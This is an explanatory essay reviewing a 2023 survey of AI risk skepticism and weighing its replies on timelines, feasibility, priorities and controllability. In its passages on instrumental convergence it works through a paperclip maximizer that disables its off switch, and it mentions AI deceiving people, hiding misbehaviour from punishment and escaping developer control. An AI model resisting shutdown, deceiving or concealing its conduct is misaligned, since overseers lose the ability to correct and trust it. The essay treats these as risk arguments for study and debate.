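# Vemir Michael Ambartsoumean's survey of skepticism about AI risk

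## What is the survey, and where did it come from?

In *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), Vemir Michael Ambartsoumean and Roman Yampolskiy collect arguments that AI is not dangerous, or not dangerous enough to worry about yet, and reply to them. Ambartsoumean is an independent researcher, and Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has written many papers on the hazards of advanced AI. They submitted the survey as a preprint on 16 February 2023. It has 60 pages and 139 references, and in the abstract they address it to AI researchers who are concerned about where the technology is going. They use "AI risk" to mean the whole range of harm that AI systems may cause, from present-day damage such as biased algorithms to human extinction.

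The newest dated sources in the survey's bibliography are from 2021, and the most common year is 2017. The 2021 sources include the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's paper "Why AI is Harder Than We Think" and a *New Yorker* essay by the writer Ted Chiang. The skeptics in the survey were therefore mostly arguing about AI as it stood before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The sources include peer-reviewed articles, blog posts, magazine columns and Medium essays, and the survey gives no rule for choosing among them.

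Searches found no other writing by Ambartsoumean, so the survey, written with Yampolskiy, is the only source for Ambartsoumean's written views. It doesn't indicate who wrote which sentence, but much of the text repeats an earlier paper that Yampolskiy wrote alone, so Ambartsoumean's contribution is probably mainly the new material. The searches also found one public appearance, a webinar held on 27 May 2023 by London Futurists, a discussion group. Both authors took part, along with Mariana Todorova, who chairs The Millennium Project's Bulgarian branch, according to that organisation's *Assessing AI Risk Skepticism* (2023). David Wood, the chair of London Futurists, moderated, and the Lifeboat Foundation's *Assessing AI Risk Skepticism* (2023) includes the recording.

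Both papers use a few terms constantly. AI safety is the research field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do about the full range of human mental work. A superintelligence would be far more capable than humans at nearly all of that work. Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence; people call it soft if it takes years and hard if it is very fast. The earlier paper, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), compares a soft takeoff to climate change, with the temperature rising a few degrees over a century, and a hard takeoff to a rise of 100 degrees in a week.

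### The 2021 paper

The 2021 paper covers who the skeptics are, what they argue and what might change their minds. It became a chapter in a conference volume in 2022.

Yampolskiy begins with the kinds of people who are skeptical. Non-experts, such as professional atheists, web developers and psychologists, comment on AI safety without any training in it. "Wrong experts" are AI researchers who know their own branch of the field but have never worked on safety. He compares them to a cement specialist deciding where a building's emergency exits should go. Professional skeptics, such as Skeptics Society founder Michael Shermer, question everything by disposition. Some doubters have not read the literature. Others have met only weak versions of the argument, or have found a flaw in one particular route to disaster and looked no further. Still others have a conflict of interest, because their careers,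 funding and stock options depend on AI development going ahead unhindered. He cites the precedent of tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He also includes ordinary biases, such as the tendency to think that bad outcomes happen to somebody else.

Yampolskiy is polite about skeptics, calling those who describe themselves that way "very smart, ethical human beings". But once his list excludes non-experts and experts in the wrong fields, the only qualified judges left are AI safety researchers, who have their own stake in the answer. He concedes in his acknowledgements that he would benefit if the field flourished, and in his conclusion he suggests handing disputed claims to juries of scientists from outside the domain. That is a decent idea, but it is hard to reconcile with his earlier advice to discount the views of people without formal training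 in the area.

The middle of the paper lists 35 objections in six classes. As far as Yampolskiy knew, nobody had made such a taxonomy for AI risk before.

- **Priorities** (five objections). Superintelligence is too far off, takeoff will be slow enough to prepare for, no clear path leads from current methods to AGI, or something else matters more, whether that is climate change or the faults of today's AI.
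- **Technical** (thirteen). This is the largest class. Superintelligence is impossible, AI cannot be conscious, it has no body, we can always turn it off, and a machine that clever would not make dumb mistakes.
- **AI safety** (five). Safety research cannot start until there is a superintelligence to experiment on, or it can never succeed. Doubts about particular risks and particular safety methods go here too.
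- **Ethical** (four). A smarter being will be a kinder one, or it deserves to replace us. Few possible minds are strictly malevolent, so we may as well gamble. A malevolent AI is no worse than a malevolent human.
- **Biased** (six). The worried researchers do not write code, most AI researchers are not worried, and talking about danger in public will cost the field its funding.
- **Miscellaneous** (two, plus a remainder that he thinks too weak to describe). Ordinary research will solve the problem by itself, or regulation will prevent it.

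Most of Ambartsoumean's replies to the objections are only a few sentences long. He responds to the idea that we could "just turn it off" by observing that computer viruses are already a very feeble sort of malevolent AI, which he thinks makes it obvious why this may not work. He answers the claim that dangerous AI must be conscious by saying that the risk does not depend on whether the machine has experiences. He says he did not go into depth with every rebuttal, and he lists 25 further objections for possible future work.

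The last part covers remedies. Yampolskiy argues that developers should have to prove a system is safe for as long as it runs. He then makes this sound nearly impossible, since nobody can prove even that a particular pit bull is safe to everyone. His main remedy for denial is education. Drawing on the risk researcher Seth Baum, he separates measures that keep misinformation from spreading, such as educating prominent voices and damaging the reputations of those who spread it, from measures that correct it afterwards, such as building expert consensus and warning people in advance. He also passes on tips for speakers: let the audience think the question through, mention well-known people who share the worry, and go easy on science fiction and vivid disasters. He concludes by raising the possibility of a temporary moratorium on AGI research, with other AI work continuing, and a government "Safe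 AI Inside" label for consumer devices.

### Denial and doubt

Yampolskiy borrowed the vocabulary of his definitions from the climate debate, citing Wikipedia's article on climate change denial in a footnote. He defines AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus" on AI risk. A research group can also be in denial if it accepts the danger but does nothing about it. He considers it pure denialism to deny that existing systems carry risks, but uses the milder term "skepticism" for doubt about future superintelligence, because the evidence there is weaker and nobody can test a machine that does not exist. He also introduces the term "AI safety skeptic" for someone who accepts the risk but doubts that safe AI is possible, either in theory or at least in practice.

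The admission about evidence is important because Yampolskiy elsewhere calls the legitimacy of the risk "undeniable". His definition of denial is weaker. It requires a scientific consensus, by which he means that of the AI safety community "and beyond it", and he cites open letters, industry coalitions and new research centres as evidence. Yet when he answers the objection that most AI researchers are not worried, he says that majorities prove nothing, since 2 + 2 = 5 would still be wrong if every mathematician believed it. This is inconsistent with using consensus to decide who is in denial. His other reply, that the objection misreports what researchers believe, is better.

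Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy distinguish skepticism from denialism by how much a person rejects. Denialists dismiss the idea that AI poses any danger, while skeptics doubt how large or likely the dangers are, or whether they deserve effort now. This distinction is easier to apply because readers don't first have to work out what the consensus is. It also no longer separates systems people can test from systems they can only imagine, which was the reason for being more lenient toward doubters of superintelligence.

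In 2021 Yampolskiy warned that unchecked denialism could damage the long-term flourishing of civilization, and he wanted people to "explicitly call-out instances of AI risk denialism". Two years later, the survey's conclusion makes both points in nearly the same words, but replaces "denialism" with "skepticism". It limits the first warning to "unmitigated" skepticism. Still, it treats someone who merely doubts that superintelligence is coming roughly as the 2021 paper treated a denier, although that paper had called skepticism about predicted future events "intellectually defensible".

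### From the old classes to the new ones

The survey reuses much of the older text. In the 2021 paper, a section headed "Too Far" addresses the objection that superintelligence is hundreds or thousands of years away, so working on it now is wasted effort. Yampolskiy replied that safety mechanisms might take even longer to develop than the machines, and that there is a non-zero chance of superintelligence arriving early. The survey repeats the objection and the reply almost word for word under the heading "Crux of Time Illusion".

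Other passages moved further. The survey has no class of technical objections, and the objections once grouped there are now spread across several parts. The claim that superintelligence is impossible has a heading nearly to itself. The objection about consciousness went to a part on human control, the one about bodies to a part on human-centred thinking, and the one about the off switch to a part on misplaced faith. The 2021 paper had classes named for subjects such as priorities, technology and ethics, and a skeptic could accept those labels without conceding anything. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy instead sort objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", so most of the headings already imply that the objections are wrong. The 2021 paper had done this with only one of its six classes, the biased objections.

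The survey drops the 2021 paper's sections on types of skeptic and on countermeasures, but keeps pieces of both. It repeats the complaint about wrong experts with a better argument, based on the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's idea of epistemic trespassing, in which experts in one field pass judgment on questions that need the evidence or skills of another. Scattered remarks still recommend education as the cure for denialism. The people whom the 2021 paper called AI safety skeptics now appear under "Giving Up on Even Trying & Large Assumptions of Faith", next to optimists who expect a superintelligence to be kind. The survey groups them together because neither sees a reason to work on safety, though they disagree about almost everything else.

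The survey mostly adds length and quotations. Yampolskiy had stated each objection in general terms and answered it once, while the survey quotes many skeptics and answers each in turn, with side arguments in the footnotes. It also answers several objections he had listed for future work, including Kevin Kelly's point that intelligence has no infinite scale, the charge that AI risk is science fiction, and the view that the benefits outweigh the dangers. It coins the term "negative anthropocentrism" (spelled "anthropocentricism" in the survey) for reserving certain abilities to humans and concluding that AI cannot be dangerous without them. The survey is long and often repetitive. *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*, a web page by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, condenses it into short claims and answers.

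The survey's main groups of objections run in the following order. Quotation marks show its own headings.

| Part of the survey | Typical claim of the skeptics |
|---|---|
| "Crux of Time Illusion" | Dangerous AI is so far off that work on it can wait. |
| Objections about priorities | Bias, unemployment, war and climate change should come first. |
| "'Something' Is Impossible Illusion" | Nobody will ever build AGI or superintelligence, or progress will stall on the way. |
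| "We Will Be in Control / The Danger is Not AI" | AI is only a tool, and the danger comes from the people who use it. |
| "Giving Up on Even Trying & Large Assumptions of Faith" | Controlling a superintelligence is hopeless, or else things will turn out well without special effort. |
| "Negative Anthropocentricism" | An AI without emotions, a body or evolved drives cannot threaten anyone. |
| "Gatekeeping, Ad Hominem, Authority Bias" | Only people who build AI can judge it, and those who raise alarms are ignorant or self-interested. |
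| "Using History to Predict the Unpredictable Future" | Society managed earlier technologies, with regulation where necessary, and will manage this one. |
| "Miscellaneous" | Various; a frequent one is that talk of danger frightens the public and holds back innovation. |

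## How does it answer those who say dangerous AI is distant, impossible or not a priority?

Many of the survey's skeptics would agree that a hostile superintelligence could do terrible harm, but they doubt that it is coming soon, or at all, or that anyone should spend money on the risk now. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer them under five headings, on time, uncertainty, other priorities, impossibility and history. They win some of these arguments easily but overstate their case in others, most of all about jobs and very small probabilities.

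### Too early to start

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who co-founded the Google Brain team, considers the future "so uncertain" that nobody can think usefully about the long-range dangers of AI, and would rather work on immediate, clearly defined problems. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who quote Ng from a paper by Seth Baum, reply that "'Hard to predict' is not equivalent to 'impossible to prepare for.'" Their better argument, from the 2021 paper, is that if making a superintelligence safe takes thirty years and building one takes twenty-five, people who wait until it looks close will be too late. They also quote Matthew Graves of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group, who argues that people lose little by starting early if the problem turns out to be easy, but lose a lot by starting late if it turns out to be hard.

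This works against Ng's argument as they quote it, because an uncertain date could be an early one. Forecasts have since shortened, which favours their reply. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that the most respected analysis of 2020 had a median estimate of about 2050 for AI powerful enough to transform the world. By 2024 many forecasts put it less than ten years away, and he proposed that people stop calling the problem "long-term". The reply still leaves open how much effort is worthwhile. A "non-zero" chance of an early superintelligence can't settle that, because almost any event has a non-zero chance of happening.

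Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, made a better case for waiting in a 2015 interview. He had no objection to raising awareness or sketching possibilities, but compared designing specific safeguards to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". An airbag designer needs to know how fast the car will be going and where the passenger sits, and in 2015 nobody had comparable information about AGI.

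Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy first reply that safety researchers, Yampolskiy in particular, have published a great deal. But the number of papers doesn't answer Littman's complaint that such papers would be futile. Their second reply is much better. AI is already in use, so safety work and new capabilities can develop side by side. By 2024 Häggström could point to two much-discussed cases in which OpenAI's GPT-4 showed signs of a talent for deception, one involving a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots out) and the other insider trading. Researchers now have real systems to test, though Littman's warning still seems fair for detailed safeguards against a machine that nobody has built.

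Another argument from uncertainty is that many things would have to go wrong. The roboticist Alan Winfield described AI catastrophe as a long string of ifs, and Michael Shermer added that a failure at any point "would negate the apocalypse". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call this incorrect because AI is already harmful, but that doesn't answer the argument. Suppose a disaster requires that superintelligence is possible, that it arrives fairly soon, and that its goals clash with ours. If each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 12.5%. Winfield and Shermer are right that every extra condition lowers the risk, but 12.5% is far too high to ignore. The argument is reassuring only if the individual chances are small.

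### Impossible in principle

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, goes further than Littman or Ng. At a European Parliament debate in October 2017 he argued that AI will never have the general intelligence it would need to threaten humanity, according to the summary by STOA (2017), the Parliament's technology assessment body. He explained why in one of the four essays in the European Parliament's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018), which also came out in Spanish as *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?*

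Bentley's "second law of AI" is that intelligence requires the right structure. Seeing, moving muscles and storing memories each need a different arrangement of neurons. He argues that simply adding more neurons or computers will therefore not produce a clever machine, and that engineers have to find the best algorithm for each kind of problem separately. He also claims that no algorithm can "outperform all others for all problems", which is the gist of the "no free lunch" theorem that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

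Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University who was on the same panel, answered that nobody has rational grounds for being so sure that a general-purpose algorithm will stay out of reach forever. He added that some existing algorithms already have an "open-ended problem-solving capacity". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy adopt his answer. It is a good one, and the theorem doesn't support Bentley's conclusion. The theorem's average includes an enormous number of problems that have no pattern and that nobody needs to solve. The theorem also applies equally to the human brain, yet people learn chess, surgery and Mandarin with the same brain. In his 2024 essay, Häggström also argues that evolution produced human intelligence by a crude local search, and that it would be bizarre if this search had found the best possible design.

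Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, writes that belief in a superhuman intelligence that keeps improving itself rests on the belief that "intelligence has an infinite scale". He objects that nothing in the universe is without limit. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy settle the point by replying that the scale need not be infinite, because a machine well above human level would be dangerous enough. Kelly also argues that nobody can say intelligence is growing exponentially without a proper measure of it. Their answer to this is weaker, because they mostly just repeat that progress is exponential.

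Test results from 2026 count against the claim that each problem needs its own algorithm. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version. Humans could solve every environment in the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, but the ARC Prize Foundation found in March 2026 that leading models scored under 1%. By November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are both general-purpose models, and nobody wrote a separate program for each type of question.

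Some evidence does favor the skeptics. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none of them met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. So a skeptic can still reasonably say that AI doesn't do the full range of human mental work. But Bentley said it never will, and I can't find anything in these results that supports that claim.

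Not everyone Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy discuss under impossibility thinks AGI is impossible. They cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who mocks careless forecasts of AGI in his essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). In the same essay, Brooks writes that "of course this is possible in principle" and wonders only whether humans are smart enough to do it.

### A tiny chance of an infinite loss

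Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy recognise that most such skeptics give superintelligence a very small but nonzero probability. They think this is enough to refute the skeptics. "If even the tiniest probability is multiplied by infinity," they write, the math seems to go against skepticism.

People usually compare risks by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. A 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive comes to 8 million expected deaths. A government or a charity can compare that figure with the expected deaths from pandemics or malaria, and use it to work out what a safety programme is worth. A programme that lowered the risk by a hundredth would save an expected 80,000 lives.

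Dangers can't be ranked by expected loss when the possible loss is infinite. One in a thousand times infinity is infinity, and so is one in a trillion times infinity, so every danger with any chance of causing an infinite loss is equally bad. By the same reasoning, safety research has an infinite expected loss if there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that it leads to extinction. Counting future generations makes the loss far larger than 8 billion lives, but the loss is still finite if the number of generations is finite.

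The argument resembles Pascal's Wager, in which Blaise Pascal reasoned that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it sensible to believe in God. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy concede in one footnote that the wager is "arguable" here, "however weak it may be", and in the next they call it "not strong enough to be convincing". It is odd that they still keep the argument in the main text, especially since their answer to Kelly didn't rely on infinity.

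Another of their footnotes suggests a better approach. It quotes the writer Magnus Vinding asking for "a clear view of the probabilities" before anyone judges the value of working on these risks. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent put a 5% chance on human-level AI leading to outcomes such as human extinction. If that meant everyone died, a 5% chance would amount to 400 million expected deaths. A skeptic may well think 5% is much too high, but would then be disputing a specific estimate.

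### Something else should come first

Even a large expected loss has to be weighed against other problems. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil argued in 2017 that algorithms already charge people with poor credit scores more for insurance and send more police to over-policed neighbourhoods. Such critics regard the fixation on the far future as elitist. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature* similarly wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

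Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy write that safety is "in no way an either-or issue". The overlap in research topics gives this some support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and present harms and the safety papers more with anticipated risks, but both groups addressed transparency, reproducibility and poor governance. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can also make larger disasters more likely.

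Funding does force a choice, since a grant can only go to one project. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy seem to accept this a page later, when they say that short-term issues may carry less weight over time. They also argue that a safe superintelligence could solve the other great threats, so work on AI risk "will dominate" the rest. If one cause dominates the others, the issue is either-or after all. This reason for funding safety research also assumes that the research will succeed.

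Some critics also claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy assert instead that revealing one danger "definitively increases awareness" of similar ones. Neither side had much evidence in early 2023. Hoes and Gilardi tested the critics' claim in three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first and third included only Americans, and the second split its 3,000 participants evenly between the United States and Britain.

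Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

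Reading headlines about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of *immediate* harms. The p-values are adjusted, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
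| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the drop of 0.42 in perceived impact looks much like distraction, and it didn't recur in the larger third study. The increase in the first study, which would support Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's argument, also became weaker when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the study. Participants in every group worried more about immediate harms from AI than existential ones. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich news release that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

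These experiments measured how individuals responded to a few headlines, but critics are often more concerned about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues arguing that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms less visible. There is a little evidence on this from a 2023 study by Grunewald, which Häggström describes. It looked at various measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after a wave of publicity about extinction that spring. These measures rose over the rest of the year, but too much else was happening to say why. ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that it also explains the surge in AI investment that critics blame on talk of extinction. So the distraction claim is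 unproven, and so is the survey's claim that attention to one danger spreads to the others.

### Arguing from the past

Bentley thinks people will shape AI to suit their needs, as they have shaped crops, cattle and pets, until it is so much a part of society that it would no more want to kill us than to kill itself. He remarks that our cats and dogs are not planning to kill all humans. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that a new kind of intelligence need not develop like the old ones, and that software already behaves in ways its programmers did not intend. The reply works, but they could have strengthened it by adding that breeders had thousands of years to get rid of dangerous animals, none of which was cleverer than the breeders.

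Bentley's second reason for expecting AI to progress slowly and stay obedient is what he calls the first law of AI, that intelligence only grows in response to difficulty. A program that reads number plates for the police will never get smarter by itself. To turn it into a general AI, engineers would have to give it ever harder and more varied problems and keep whatever succeeded. Bentley means this to be comforting, but it also roughly describes how AI companies train their models today, with enormous budgets, so people are already working hard to meet his condition for growing intelligence.

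Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer arguments from history by saying that AI is unprecedented, but they also use such arguments themselves. They answer the claim that regulation will deal with AI as it dealt with other technologies by pointing to the poor record of laws against hacking, viruses and spam. That is a sensible reply, but they can't consistently rely on history here while rejecting skeptics' appeals to it.

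Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are most confident that AI will break with the past when they discuss jobs, which they cover under impossibility. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, had written that "jobs won't be eliminated that quickly", and others said that AI, like earlier technologies, would not replace human workers. They call such claims "readily disproven" and write that AI will eventually have a strong effect on all occupations. Brooks had mocked a forecast that robots would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from 1 million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years, and noted that no robots were doing those jobs at the time.

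The American figures for late 2026 don't look like mass unemployment. HRD America put the jobless rate at 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled. *Fortune* reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered, is more worrying. It found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, mainly because employers had not hired people in the first place, and it named AI as a possible cause. So Pinker was closer to the truth about speed, and nobody could have "readily disproven" him in 2023, though the white-collar figures make it harder to say that nothing is happening.

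Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University would expect AI to affect jobs slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the best current argument from history. They class electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from building useful products and from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Adoption is slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with time for institutions to adapt, and they favour policies that make society more resilient over ones that assume a superintelligence is about to arrive.

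Replying that AI is progressing faster than any earlier technology doesn't answer this argument, which already allows for rapid progress in the laboratory. The evidence from 2026 fits the argument fairly well, since FrontierMath scores rose from 5% to nearly 100% in fourteen months while unemployment stayed low. The argument is weaker for dangers that don't depend on adoption, such as a system escaping its developer's control during testing. AI companies can also adopt their own products at once, and Häggström thinks that AI able to match humans at AI research could make development orders of magnitude faster. So although history is a decent guide to how quickly offices and hospitals will change, it is much less useful for predicting what could happen inside an AI company.

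## How does it answer those who say advanced AI would be controllable or harmless?

Some skeptics accept that very capable AI may arrive but expect no catastrophe, because they think people will stay in charge of it or it will have no reason to hurt anyone. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer them in the parts on control, on faith and giving up, and on negative anthropocentrism. They base most of their replies on two ideas, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, which they invoke often but barely explain.

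### The paperclip maximizer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose only job is to make paperclips. Michael Shermer retells the story in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Scientific American, 2017). The machine uses up its raw materials, then takes any atoms within reach, including those in people, and eventually fills the universe with paperclips and paperclip makers. The goal is silly, but the argument is meant to apply to almost any goal.

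The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. In Matthew Graves's example, a system ranks its plans by the number of paperclips it expects from each. Given a choice between writing poetry and building a paperclip factory, it will choose the factory, however eloquently somebody argues for the poetry. Making the system more intelligent would improve its estimates, but give it no reason to rank plans by anything else.

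Instrumental convergence is the claim, from Bostrom and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, that agents with very different goals would seek similar means. The paperclip machine will make more paperclips if it keeps running, gets more metal and energy, and stops people from changing its goal. A chess machine would benefit from much the same things. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a skeptical blog post, sums up the idea as goals that always justify the means.

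Suppose a machine makes 1,000 paperclips a day for 100 days, with a 30% chance that its owners will switch it off after day 10. The expected total is 0.7 × 100,000 + 0.3 × 10,000, or 73,000 paperclips. If the machine spends five days disabling the switch instead of making paperclips, the total becomes 95,000, so a system that maximizes the count will disable the switch even if it has no fear of death. But if the owners order only 5,000 paperclips, the machine finishes on day 5 and gains nothing by disabling the switch.

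The argument depends on a system that chooses plans by their long-run results, has an open-ended goal, and is able to resist its owners. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies only that a highly intelligent machine with a terrible goal is possible, not how likely anyone is to build one. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy rely on the thesis too heavily when they write that it "directly" demonstrates that superintelligence does not imply benevolence, since that is more or less the thesis itself, not a proof of it.

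### Does it have to want anything?

Steven Pinker wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that "being smart is not the same as wanting something," and he asked why an intelligent system would want to disable its safeguards. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy notice that this is orthogonality "in the opposite direction". Pinker concludes that a clever machine need not want power, while Bostrom concludes from the same idea that it need not want what is good for us. Instrumental convergence would answer Pinker's question, since the safeguards may keep the machine from reaching its goal. Strangely, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy don't use that argument here. They reply only that nobody knows what goals a machine will have, so people should prepare.

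The survey has a stronger answer to another of Pinker's arguments. In a 2018 article, he wrote that the ability to balance conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an add-on to it, so a brilliant machine wouldn't cause havoc by misunderstanding its orders. The survey answers that knowing what people want is different from doing it. This is hard for Pinker to reject, because he has said himself that goals are extraneous to intelligence.

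Shermer thinks that a computer that "wants" to make paperclips must have emotions. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote at length a reply from Olle Häggström, who gives the example of a heat-seeking missile. The missile steers toward a warm vehicle without feeling any aggression, and nobody concludes that it is harmless. This refutes the claim about emotions, but it doesn't show that an AI would adopt new aims, because engineers gave the missile its target.

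Shermer also quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who says that an AI with wants will face rewards and punishments, "including punishments from us for behaving badly". But people can punish only the bad behaviour they detect, so the threat of punishment gives the AI a reason to hide it.

Pinker and Shermer suspect that people who worry about AI are projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. Émile Torres replied in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2017 that experts worry about misaligned goals. Torres compared our position to that of ants, whose colonies people destroy to build things, usually without having anything against ants.

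Jackisch, a blogger at *The Oakland Futurist*, made a more detailed attack in 2016, going through Omohundro's predictions one at a time. The objections are as Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy report them.

| Omohundro's prediction | Jackisch's objection | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve itself. | It can make separate tools instead, and "good enough" is often enough. | Partly. Better tools would also make it more powerful. |
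| AI will try to be rational. | Humans came out on top without being particularly rational. | Poorly. It suggests that an AI could dominate without being rational either. |
| AI will preserve its goals. | Systems whose goals evolve may outcompete systems with fixed ones. | Well against the paperclip story, but changing goals bring dangers of their own. |
| AI will acquire resources. | It won't bother if it can reach its goal without them. | Well for limited goals, poorly for open-ended ones. |

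Jackisch mainly objects that Omohundro offers no mechanism for these drives, which living things got from evolution. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, likewise traces the impulse to dominate to a survival instinct that AI never needed to evolve. The paperclip calculation supplies a mechanism, because planning alone can produce the behaviour. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy mention this but then call Jackisch's objections "simply alternative methods for machines to dominate". They add that if someone refutes one drive, another might lead to the same danger. That may be true, but it means no objection to a particular drive could count against their argument.

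Rohin Shah's better objection is that AI systems may not be maximizers at all. Shah was a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley when AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, interviewed him in August 2019 for *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He said that training gives a neural network rules of thumb that tend to earn reward, and that the network follows them without searching for whatever would earn the most. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people pursue many other things and can be talked into changing their goals. Shah said this mostly made him less confident in the arguments for risk, and he didn't offer it as proof of safety.

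Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that humans are not complete optimizers "while AI systems can indeed be", but they give no evidence that the systems people build will be complete optimizers. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives a more useful reason to expect goal-directed systems, which is that they are likely to be economically valuable. AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so she was right about the demand. But an agent that finishes a software project is still very different from one that maximizes a single quantity forever.

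### Would a cleverer machine be a kinder one?

Other skeptics expect AI to have goals but think those goals will be good. They point out that people have become less violent and more inclusive as their societies have advanced, and expect a superintelligence to continue the trend. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that plenty of intelligent people in sophisticated societies are not benevolent. This shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, though a skeptic could still argue that it makes kindness more likely.

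Their best argument, from an interview with Häggström, answers the view that a superintelligence will discover the truth about morality and act on it. That view requires that moral truths exist, that the machine can learn them, and that knowing them motivates it. A machine might understand that something is wrong and do it anyway. Even a machine that did act on moral truth might not be good for us. If the correct morality is to maximize pleasure minus suffering, humans may turn out to be an inefficient way of producing pleasure.

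Melanie Mitchell's view of intelligence is more of a threat to orthogonality. She argues that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense. If that holds for all high intelligence, engineers can't attach just any goal to a "pure" intellect. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy object that she offers no direct argument against orthogonality, but this is one, even if it rests on evidence from a single species. They fairly add that a machine with human common sense and biases could be dangerous in the way humans are.

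### Negative anthropocentrism

Mitchell appears in the survey's section on negative anthropocentrism, where skeptics treat some human quality as a requirement for danger. In a 2017 paper, for example, Adriana Braga and Robert Logan argue that only humans can have qualities such as curiosity, imagination, purpose, wisdom "and even humor". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that most safety researchers aren't worried that a deadly superintelligence would have a poor sense of humor.

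Some skeptics also argue that an AI would need a body. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio claim that software can act only if it contains a command connected to some physical device. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that a system with internet access could hire people, pay them in digital currency or interfere with connected equipment. Curtis Yarvin's objection is harder to answer. He argues that a mind can only guess at patterns until it runs experiments in the physical world, and that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that an AI could still do damage "short of world domination", which is reasonable but concedes part of the position they were defending.

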